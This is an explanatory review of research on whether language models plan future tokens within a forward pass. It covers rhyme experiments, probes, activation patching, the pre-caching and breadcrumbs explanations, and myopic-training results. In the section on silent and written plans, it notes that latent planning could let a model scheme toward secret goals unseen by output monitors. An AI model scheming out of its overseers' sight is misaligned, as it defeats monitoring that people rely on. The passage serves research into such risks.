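# How far ahead language models plan within a single forward pass

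## What planning inside a forward pass means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it runs the same computation, called a forward pass, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. Yet such models write rhymed verse and working programs, in which an early word often has to suit a later one. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model's internal state holds information about words it will write several tokens later, how far ahead that information extends, and whether it counts as planning.

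Most of the evidence from inside models comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, and from open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer models may plan further ahead even if these plan only a short way.

### How a transformer writes a line

Most current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes a transformer as a row of columns, one for each token of the text so far. At the bottom of each column, the network turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position in the sequence. The vector then passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers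 call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

Inside a layer, a feedforward network works on each column separately. Attention carries information from one column to another, and nothing else in the network does. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and every position j produces a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The head takes the dot product of qᵢ with each kⱼ, scales it by the square root of the vectors' length, and converts the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. Position i then receives the weighted sum

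Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, taken over all j ≤ i.

The condition j ≤ i means that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. During training the model receives the whole text at once, so a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

A final matrix at the top of the last column converts the hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token, such as the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs a new pass for the new column.

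Because of the causal mask, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so any information it contains about later text was there before that text was written. Attention in each layer reads the outputs of the layer below at earlier positions, so later positions cannot attend to anything an earlier position computes in its last layer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The immediate task of the forward pass at the line break is to predict "His". If that pass also computes a representation of "rabbit", the representation stays in the hidden states at that position, and the later passes at "His", "hunger" and the rest can access it through attention.

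"Planning within a single forward pass" can mean two things. On the strict reading, the model forms the plan and uses it in the same pass to produce the next token. On the looser reading, it forms the plan in one pass and carries it out in later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, start from the established fact that transformers prepare information at one position which later passes use. They ask whether training produces this preparation because it helps those later passes ("pre-caching") or only as a by-product ("breadcrumbs"). For the couplet, the question is how far the pass at the line break already determines the second line. It can only make some continuations more probable than others, because it ends before the software has picked even the word "His". If the software samples at random, an unlikely draw can still lead to a different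 line.

### Improvising a rhyme and planning one

The model could have improvised, choosing each word only when it was due. In that case, grammar and topic alone produced "His hunger was like a starving", and the rhyme affected only the last word. The forward pass at "starving" could attend to "grab it" for the sound and "carrot" for the meaning, and "rabbit" fits both. Or the model could have planned, choosing "rabbit" at the line break, or at least making it a strong candidate, and then writing the line to end with it.

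The finished couplet does not show which of these happened, because attention keeps the first line available at every step and a model that improvised could therefore rhyme too. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the researchers expected improvisation. They guessed that one path through the network would handle sense and another rhyme, and that the two would meet at the final word. Their experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku pointed to planning instead.

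A model that improvises may reach the end of a line where no rhyming word fits. For example, "rabbit" fits after "Like a starving" but hardly after "His hunger was a powerful", where "habit", which also rhymes, would fit. If a model plans, the words before the rhyme should therefore depend on which rhyme it has planned.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use the same couplet to define both strategies and distinguish them by when interfering with the model's representation of the rhyme word has an effect. If the model improvises, the interference has an effect only at the position just before that word, and interfering earlier in the line changes neither the rhyme nor the words leading up to it.

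### Forward and backward planning

Planning towards "rabbit" has two parts. Forward planning means holding a representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word. Backward planning means choosing the words in between so that they lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of some word or concept t meets two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the representation must cause the model to write t at position n + k, with k greater than 1. It must also cause the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning one into which t fits. The condition on k excludes ordinary next-token prediction, so a "rabbit" representation that appears only at "starving", the word just before "rabbit", does not count.

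*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, representations that encode properties of a later goal word. Backward planning is using those representations to generate the words before the goal. The representations have to help cause the goal word only in what the paper calls successful planning, where the words in between must also make the goal word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen include causation in their definition of forward planning, which seems safer because a hidden state can contain information without that information affecting the output. Under both definitions, the planned item need not be a single word. A model can already be planning forward when it has settled on a rhyme sound but not yet on "rabbit" or "habit".

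Forward planning can occur without backward planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well form a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas", two tokens before it writes "Austin". Deleting that representation may stop the model from writing the city's name, which would satisfy the forward condition. For backward planning, the representation would have to cause the model to write "is", the only word in between. That is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" after "The capital of Texas" without knowing which city comes next.

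Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Here the article depends on the noun, because "an" is correct only before a vowel sound. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" has worked backwards from its goal, though only by one word.

### Readable, used, and shaping the line

Claims about foresight come in three strengths. Suppose a model writes the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The weakest claim is that an observer can decode later text from a hidden state, for example because something in the state at the line break before this line correlates with "rabbit". A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so that changing it changes the last word of the line. The strongest is that the information also shapes the words leading up to "rabbit", "His hunger was like a starving".

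Researchers test the weakest claim with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as the coming rhyme word, from the hidden state at a given layer and position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses about the simplest kind, trained on 1,000 couplets. The probe multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector and turns the result into probabilities over the vocabulary.

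A probe can succeed without establishing that the model plans. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, Hanna and Ameisen note, a probe could probably predict many of the later tokens, though the task requires no planning. Ma and Rui raise a possibility more relevant to the couplet. If attention only copies the sound of "grab it" into the line-break column, a probe will find rhyme information there even if no later pass reads it. A probe may also learn to compute the answer itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's ability more than the model's. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues probe only for quantities that the probe could not have computed.

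To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it. In steering, they add a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model generates and see how the text changes. To get their vector, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states over first lines that end in one rhyme, then subtract the average over first lines that end in another. They multiply the result by 1.5 and add it to the hidden state at a single token.

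Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one prompt with a hidden state from another. For example, a researcher runs the model on the carrot line and on a line ending in "fright", then copies the hidden state at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the model now completes the carrot line with a rhyme for "fright", the copied state contained information about the rhyme.

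Patching uses a hidden state that the model produced on another prompt, but it also copies everything else that prompt left at that position. A steering vector isolates a single contrast, but it can push the hidden state to values that ordinary text would not produce. Nainani and colleagues don't count cases where steering only makes the output incoherent.

Ma and Rui use separate terms for the first two claims. They use "planning-compatible representation" where a probe decodes the rhyme markedly better than it does elsewhere, and "causally active planning site" where swapping the hidden state redirects the rhyme. The first can occur without the second. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break, but swapping the hidden state there had almost no effect.

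It also matters where an intervention works. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that changing the rhyme by intervening right next to the rhyme word is compatible with improvisation, because the intervention may be acting directly on the choice of the next token. The couplet is evidence of planning only if intervening at the line break, before the rest of the line is written, changes the rhyme.

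The strongest claim about planning requires a test of the words between the early position and the planned word. Nainani and colleagues subtract a candidate representation at an early position and let the model continue writing. They look for three changes: the next token differs, at least one more difference appears before the planned word, and the planned word itself no longer appears. These changes show that the early representation influences the whole stretch, but not quite that the original words were leading up to the original rhyme, since merely disrupting the line would also make it come out different.

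Maar and colleagues test the words leading up to the rhyme more directly. They take a second line that the model has written, remove the first line and the final word, and have the model supply a final word. For the carrot couplet, this would mean giving the model only "His hunger was like a starving" and counting how often the next word still rhymes with "grab it". If it rhymes more often than chance, the wording itself favours that rhyme, which is what backward planning should produce.

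### Tokens and decision steps

How far ahead a model plans within a forward pass can be measured in two units, and results in one can't be converted into the other. The first unit is the token. At the line break, the next token is "His", and "rabbit" comes six tokens after "His" if each word counts as one token. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) measures foresight in tokens during written reasoning by checking how well a hidden state predicts the tokens up to eight places ahead.

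The second unit is the decision step, which is one of the successive inferences a model has to make to get the next token right. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) counts these steps with a puzzle in which several paths of equal length run outwards from one starting point. The model receives a jumbled list of the links and the far end of one path, and must name the first stop on the way there. The answer is the next token, so the model looks zero tokens ahead. But to find it, the model has to trace the path link by link within a single pass, which has a fixed number of layers. A longer path takes more steps.

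A model counting in twos is the reverse case, since it can plan many tokens ahead with almost no work. The couplet lies between the two. "Rabbit" is six tokens beyond the next one, but choosing it may take only a step or two, finding the sound and then a word with that sound that suits a carrot. A long horizon in tokens is therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning, and a model limited to a few decision steps could still choose a word well in advance. Step counts fit the strict reading of "a single forward pass", in which one column does all the computation, while token counts mostly fit the looser reading, in which later columns use what an earlier one computed.

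### Silent plans and written ones

Models can also plan in their output, by writing out intermediate reasoning in a chain of thought before answering. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it exists only in hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen call implicit planning "latent", and Lindsey and colleagues describe a model as doing this sort of reasoning "in its head", meaning during the forward pass.

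Writing out a plan is mechanically very different from planning silently. A written token becomes input for every later pass, and writing it gives the model another full run through its layers. A written plan can continue for as many steps as there is room for text, while a silent one has to fit into what a pass can compute and store. If Claude had first written a note to end on "rabbit", the note would explain the rhyme. Xu and colleagues similarly switched off the separate reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when they tested it, so that the answer had to come from a single pass.

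People need tools like those above to read a plan that a model hasn't written down. This is why Hanna and Ameisen connect latent planning with scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. A model good at latent planning might scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output.

The two kinds of plan can overlap, however. Each token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass, and that pass may already hold the answer that the written steps appear to work out. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. They interpret this as implicit planning, in which the model settles on the answer and then writes a chain of thought that leads to it, just as it settles on "rabbit" before writing the words that lead up to it.

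## Why next-token training could reward preparation

For most of a language model's training, its score at each position depends on the probability it gave to the actual next token. At the line break in the carrot couplet, storing information about "rabbit" doesn't change the score for predicting "His". It therefore isn't obvious how this scoring could have taught models to store information for later passes.

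### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In Wu and colleagues' pre-caching explanation, the stored information doesn't help predict the next token. In their breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best help predict the next token are also the ones later passes need.

A model is pre-caching when it computes information at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones. It leaves breadcrumbs when the information it computes to predict the next token also turns out to be useful later. Evidence that later predictions use earlier information is not enough on its own to distinguish the two.

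In the couplet, computing "rabbit" at the line break would be pre-caching if it did not help predict "His". But suppose the pass at "carrot" represents the topic of food because that helps predict the words right after it. If the pass at "starving" later uses that topic to predict "rabbit", the topic was a breadcrumb.

Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they define pre-caching. The term concerns what training rewarded and does not imply intention. It also covers simple record-keeping that few people would call planning. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. A mechanism called an induction head can then supply the name. An early layer records, at "Okafor", that the previous token was "Ms", and at the second "Ms" a later layer finds that record and copies the name. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token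 Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives induction heads as an example of what a model could not deliberately learn without pre-caching.

A model can also plan without pre-caching. If it works out "accountant" in order to choose "an" over "a", it is improving its next prediction. This counts as planning under the definition Hanna and Ameisen use, but in Wu and colleagues' terms it is closer to a breadcrumb.

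### The training signal, position by position

Let ℓᵢ be the expected loss at position i, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, averaged over the training text. The total loss is the sum over positions. A single set of weights θ runs at every position, which makes it hard to see which position is helping which. Wu and colleagues therefore pretend that each position has its own copy, θᵢ. Because of the causal mask, ℓᵢ depends only on the copies up to i:

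ℓ(θ₁, …, θₙ) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ₁, …, θᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Setting all the copies equal to θ again, the chain rule gives the gradient for the shared weights as a sum over the copies:

∇θ ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, taken over all j ≥ i

Each term measures how the loss at position j would respond if only the weights at position i changed. With three positions, the terms form an upper-triangular table:

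| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 1 | ∇θ₁ ℓ₁ | ∇θ₁ ℓ₂ | ∇θ₁ ℓ₃ |
| Weights at 2 | 0 | ∇θ₂ ℓ₂ | ∇θ₂ ℓ₃ |
| Weights at 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇θ₃ ℓ₃ |

The three diagonal terms reward each position for its own prediction. The three terms above the diagonal reach a position through attention and reward it for helping later ones. The gradient ∇θ₁ ℓ₃ has two routes, because position 3 can attend directly to the hidden states at position 1 or to those at position 2, which already contain information from position 1.

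Suppose a small change to the weights at position 1 would raise ℓ₁ by 0.02, lower ℓ₂ by 0.01 and lower ℓ₃ by 0.04. The total loss would fall by 0.03, so ordinary training favours the change even though it makes the prediction at position 1 worse. Training on the diagonal terms alone would discourage it. Next-token training can therefore reward preparation in principle, because the total includes the losses at later positions.

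A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 above the diagonal. These counts don't show how much the future matters, since many of the terms may be tiny. Those above the diagonal may also favour the same changes as the diagonal terms, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write out the same sum and call its two parts "prediction" and "state". They suspected that the two parts compete, because both shape the same hidden states. To test this, they inserted an extra position after every token to make the prediction, leaving the ordinary position for later positions to read. This change lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 at five model sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

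Some of that improvement came from the additional computation, since a control model with the same extra step but no separation also beat the standard design. The control was still about 0.02 worse than the separated model. If the best features for the present were always the best for the future, separating them should not help, so the gap suggests a small conflict between the two.

### A third source: shared weights

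The derivation uses separate copies of the weights, but a real model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds for one position can appear at others where it has no use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They divide the gradient for a given hidden state into a direct part from the next token, a pre-cached part from later tokens, and a shared part that bypasses that hidden state.

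In the couplet, circuit sharing could produce a trace of "rabbit" at the line break even if training had never rewarded preparation. At "starving", training directly rewards a mechanism that predicts "rabbit" by combining the sound of "grab it" with the topic of the line. The same weights run at the line break, where the sound and the topic are also available.

Rofin and colleagues measured the three parts of the gradient in a small transformer trained on random games of Othello. The model represents some board squares even when they have no effect on which moves are legal next. The direct part's contribution to these representations was indistinguishable from zero. On their scale, the 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part. Shared weights therefore probably did more than pre-caching to produce features that were useless for the next move.

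They also looked at Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They deleted one feature at a time and measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. They treated features with a high ratio as probably pre-cached. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a hidden state. The map relied less on features with high ratios, and they regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about typical text, but they trained the map on a broad mixture of documents, so a mechanism specific to rhyme would have little effect on the result.

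### Myopic models and the myopia gap

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues define a model that does none at the expense of the present. A model is myopic if every pass does as well as it can on its own next token, taking as given whatever the earlier passes left behind. With separate weights for each position, the condition is

θ̃ᵢ minimises ℓᵢ(θ̃₁, …, θ̃ᵢ₋₁, θᵢ) over θᵢ, for every i.

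Shared weights need more care. Minimising ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) would change the earlier passes along with the present one, which would reward preparation again. The definition therefore holds the past fixed and varies only the last argument:

θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ.

So θ̃ has to be the best choice for the present when θ̃ itself has also produced the past.

The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best myopic model compared with the best model of any kind:

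gap = min ℓ(θ̃, …, θ̃) over myopic θ̃ − min ℓ(θ, …, θ) over all θ

The gap in loss between the best myopic model and the best model overall can't be negative, because the myopic models are a subset of all models. Stated formally, the breadcrumbs hypothesis is that this gap is small. The gap depends on both the architecture and the dataset, so the same architecture can need pre-caching for arithmetic but not for prose. Wu and colleagues found a large gap on an artificial task built to require preparation and a small one for GPT-2 on ordinary text.

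The gap compares two ideal models and says little about any particular trained one. For a trained model with weights θ*, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

bonus(θ*) = max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

Here the trained model supplies all the earlier hidden states, and new weights θ are used only for the current pass. The bonus is how much the best choice of θ would reduce next-token loss. It is at least zero because θ* is one of the options. A large bonus means the trained model gives up accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues estimate the bonus by training a second network of the same design that reads the first network's frozen hidden states.

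### How a small gap can hide a large trade-off

Forcing a position to be myopic lets it use all its capacity to predict its own next token, which lowers its loss. It also removes whatever that position would have prepared for later positions, which raises their loss. The myopia gap is the increase minus the decrease, summed over positions.

Wu and colleagues derive this split one position at a time. With every position before i already myopic, they compare the lowest total loss possible when i must be myopic too with the lowest possible when i is free. The positions after i re-optimise in both cases. The difference divides into a change at i, the myopia bonus, and a change at later positions, the "myopia malus". (In this derivation the bonus is a change in loss and so comes out negative, whereas the local bonus above is positive.)

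Suppose that myopia would improve a model's present predictions by 0.50 and worsen its later ones by 0.52. The gap is only 0.02, even though the unrestricted model devotes much of its capacity to later predictions. If the two changes were 0.01 and 0.03 instead, the gap would be the same, but the unrestricted model would hardly be preparing at all. A small gap therefore shows that some myopic model could do about as well, but it doesn't show whether the unrestricted model is myopic.

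Wu and colleagues use the local version because measuring the exact bonus would take a separate optimisation for every position, and each of those could be a full training run.

Both measures can miss preparation that doesn't worsen the current prediction. If the pass at the line break has spare capacity, it can compute "rabbit" without making "His" any less likely. Its weights are then still among the best for predicting the immediate next token, so they qualify as myopic and the local bonus is zero. But a training method that blocks all reward for preparation would not favor those particular weights. A gap measured by training can therefore include this kind of preparation, which the formal gap leaves out.

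### What the convergence theorem assumes

The obvious way to train a myopic model is to drop the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. Wu and colleagues call this myopic descent. In their implementation, attention reads an identical copy of the earlier hidden states, and no gradient flows back through that copy. The key and value weights applied to the copy are treated as part of the current pass, so they still learn from its loss.

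Their theorem gives conditions under which myopic descent converges to a myopic model. The function f(x, y) is the total loss when weights x produced the past and weights y handle the present. With a suitable step size, the method converges if f is smooth, strongly convex and forward-biased. Smoothness limits how fast the slope can change between points. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, like a bowl, so it has a single minimum.

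Forward bias is needed because the weights are shared. Each step changes the past as well as the present, which moves the target. Take a model with a single weight and

f(x, y) = 2.5x² − 2xy + 0.5y².

This is a smooth bowl, and its myopic solution is zero. Myopic descent follows the slope in y, which is y − 2x, or −y when x and y are equal, so starting from 1, every step moves the weight further from zero. Forward bias rules this out by requiring the curvature in the present weights to outweigh the interaction with the past ones. The example fails this condition because the two values are 1 and −2, and their sum would have to be positive. Wu and colleagues consider the condition plausible for transformers, since the past acts only through attention while the present acts through both attention and feedforward layers.

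The loss of a real network, however, isn't strongly convex. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the behaviour, so the minimum isn't unique. Smoothness also fails for networks with ReLU units, which Wu and colleagues used in their artificial task, because a ReLU's response has a sharp corner. They also trained with AdamW, a more elaborate method than the plain descent in the theorem. The theorem gives a good reason to block the off-diagonal terms, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is the best myopic model, so part of a measured gap could come from worse optimisation.

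### What teacher forcing takes away

An early position can affect later ones through its hidden states or through the token the model chooses there. In training on existing text, only the hidden states have this effect, because the model always receives the correct preceding text, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. If the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an" before "accountant", its loss at that position increases, but the training text still supplies "an" as the next input. When the model generates its own text, an "a" it chooses stays in the context and affects the words that follow.

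In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the right early token at all. They distinguish this problem from the familiar complaint about compounding errors. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 86%. But a model with that error rate has still learned to predict well, and a program that checked its output and backtracked might correct the answer.

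Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author had to have the backstory in mind before writing the conflict. A model in training receives the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it can get the resolution right by simple deduction. They call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the resolution teaches it little more about how the story fits together, and it has to learn to write the conflict from the loss on the conflict's tokens alone.

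That loss may be a very poor guide. Suppose the right early token depends on five operations in sequence, with ten candidates for each. With feedback after every operation, a learner needs at most 50 trials. If one wrong operation spoils the final answer and the learner gets feedback only on that answer, it has 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of operations. They confirmed the failure on a path-finding puzzle, where trained models chose the first step at random. The application to stories remains a conjecture. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the term "exposure bias" for a problem that can follow in use, when a model that always received correct text in training has to continue from its own mistake.

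Teacher forcing still leaves some pressure to plan, because the people who wrote the training text often planned it. A poet who has settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme writes "like a starving" to lead up to it, and a model that has guessed the rhyme can predict those words better. But the benefit may be small, and planning may use a lot of the model's resources. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their loss.

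### Training on the model's own output

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that on-policy reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan. In this kind of training, the model writes its own text and receives a reward for the result, so a bad early choice has consequences. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it. The simplest form of the method has the loss

−R Σₘ log p(uₘ₊₁ | u₁, …, uₘ),

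where the u's are tokens the model wrote itself and R is the reward for the whole text. Since R multiplies every term, a successful rhyme raises the probability of the words that led up to it as well as that of the rhyme.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 covered here tests the hypothesis cleanly. In the closest training study, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Training on fixed examples led it to memorise which points tended to occur together, and reinforcement learning did better. But they prove that the loss is the same as in ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct paths when the reward is one for a correct path and zero otherwise. The advantage came mainly from exploration, which added new correct paths to the data.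 They did not look for stored plans, and their analysis assumes that each prediction depends only on the current point and the destination. Better performance after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of more lookahead inside the model.

Other researchers have compared base models, which have only had the initial training on text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. This tuning often combines supervised examples with reinforcement learning, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of on-policy training. Nainani and colleagues expected instruction tuning to strengthen planning. They took 24 programming tasks that the tuned Gemma-2-2B solved and, by their test, it had planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned on those 13 too, but sometimes towards the wrong token, and the researchers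 concluded that tuning refines planning without creating it. The sample is small, and the comparison was bound to favour the tuned model because they selected tasks it had solved.

Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3 models. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an" to suit an upcoming noun, but the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" when the upcoming number was one. They attribute the difference to the training data, since the number task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning.

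Longer texts offer some behavioural evidence. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) examined models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that, across 100 answers to one question about Python and JavaScript, the same long passages recurred word for word in the same order. It interprets these passages as a blueprint for the answer, though a model could reproduce a familiar outline without representing its later parts in advance.

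Planning does not seem to require reinforcement learning, at least over a single line of verse. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models, nearly half of them base models. The tuned versions generally rhymed better, but in every model the words leading up to the rhyme favoured it more often than chance, even after the researchers removed the first line.

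## Experiments that block preparation during training

Wu and colleagues ran the first direct test of the two explanations in 2024. They trained pairs of transformers on the same data, one in the ordinary way and one by myopic descent, which removes the reward for helping later positions. The myopic models should predict much worse if ordinary models depend on pre-caching, and about as well if ordinary models rely mostly on breadcrumbs.

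### A task that requires preparation

They started with an artificial task in which breadcrumbs are no help. The model reads 64 random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, drawn from a normal distribution. With each number comes a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

yₙ = xₙ when zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) when zₙ = 1.

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number, but when it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer. It is needed only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions.

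A two-layer transformer could solve this in two ways. In the pre-caching algorithm, the first layer computes sin(10xₙ) at every position and stores it in the hidden state. Attention in the second layer collects the ten stored sines, and the feedforward network outputs either their sum or xₙ, depending on the switch. In the brute-force algorithm, the first layer does nothing useful, so the second layer has to collect the ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once. Computing this function of ten variables is much harder for a network of the same size than computing a function of one.

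The table gives each model's error, divided by p to make the rows comparable. The second column follows from the set-up, in which a stored sine goes unused with probability (1 − p)¹⁰.

| p | Stored sines never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always answered zero would score 1.26. At p = 0.3, the ordinary model was almost perfect, while the myopic one was only slightly better than always answering zero. Even at p = 0.01, where nine in ten stored sines are never used, the ordinary model had less than a tenth of the myopic model's error.

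Results from linear probes on the ordinary model matched each step of the pre-caching algorithm. Before the first layer, the hidden state reflected only xₙ. After the first layer, a probe could read sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines, and after the second, it could read the earlier ones too. The ten earlier sines all lay along one direction, as expected if the model stores their sum. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰. In the myopic model, individual neurons suggested that it used a crude version of brute force.

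More training would probably not have helped the myopic model. *Distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary that Wilson Wu reviewed, includes a reply from the researchers that the ordinary model's loss was near zero for most of the 30 million training sequences, while the myopic model's loss stayed at its starting level throughout.

Next-token training can therefore produce pre-caching when a task requires it. The model here stores an intermediate result that a later position may need, but it doesn't choose a future output, unlike a model that chooses "rabbit" before writing the line.

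### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For their language experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They cut each passage to 64 tokens. Besides the ordinary and myopic models, they trained two others for comparison. The "locally myopic" model reads the ordinary model's frozen hidden states at earlier positions and learns only to predict the next token. The "transformer bigram" receives nothing from earlier positions, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. Losses are measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

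| Model | What it reads from earlier positions | Reward for helping later positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own hidden states | Yes | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own hidden states | No | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | The ordinary model's hidden states | No | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | Nothing | No | 5.33 |

Access to the past lowers loss by 2.05 nats, from 5.33 without it to 3.28 for the ordinary model. The myopic model achieves 1.93 nats of that reduction, about 94%, using hidden states that training never rewarded for being useful later. This is the main evidence for breadcrumbs. The remaining 0.12 nats is the measured myopia gap, which means the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic model does, as a geometric average.

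The locally myopic model helps show whether this small gap hides a large trade-off. It uses the same past hidden states as the ordinary model, but its current pass isn't trained to prepare for later tokens. Its advantage of 0.02 therefore estimates how much preparation worsens the ordinary model's next-token prediction. This may be a slight underestimate, because the local myopia bonus is defined for the best possible weights, which training may not have found. The locally myopic and myopic models have the same training goal but use different past hidden states. The difference between them, 0.14, estimates how much more useful the ordinary model's hidden states are for later predictions. These figures suggest that preparation in GPT-2 does little harm to next-token prediction and brings a modest benefit.

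The trade-off is visible when the loss is broken down by position. Wu and colleagues ran both models over a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. The myopic model predicted better at the start of each window but fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. Its average loss was 4.77, against 4.67 for the ordinary model. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary model uses some of its capacity at early positions to prepare for later ones. Because the gap widens along the window, it might be larger in a text of several thousand tokens than it was under the 64-token limit.

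A reviewer of the *Distillation* post asked whether equal training time was unfair to the myopic model. The researchers replied that any unfairness would only inflate the gap between the two models, which would strengthen their conclusion that GPT-2 does little pre-caching. They are right about the effect of such unfairness, but short training could also shrink the gap. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 294 million tokens in this experiment, while Monea and colleagues trained a model of similar size on 20 billion. If models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, training may have ended before the ordinary GPT-2 learned to plan much, so blocking planning would have made little difference.

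### Multiplication and padding

The same GPT-2 design showed a much larger gap on arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained it on 10 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote each number backwards and padded it with zeros, so 73 padded to four digits became "3 7 0 0". An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

Both models solved nearly every problem in which the first number had at most three digits. On problems multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. Neither model could multiply two eight-digit numbers. The digits of a problem are random, so working on the product while reading them barely helps the model predict the next token, and only the losses on later tokens can train the model to do it.

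They then kept the problems to five digits and changed only the padding. Predicting the next padding zero takes almost no computation, so the model can use those forward passes for other work. When the padding increased from five digits to ten, the ordinary model improved, solving 99% of problems with two five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5% on the same problems. Wu and colleagues think that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, and that training did not reward the myopic model for learning to compute during the extra passes.

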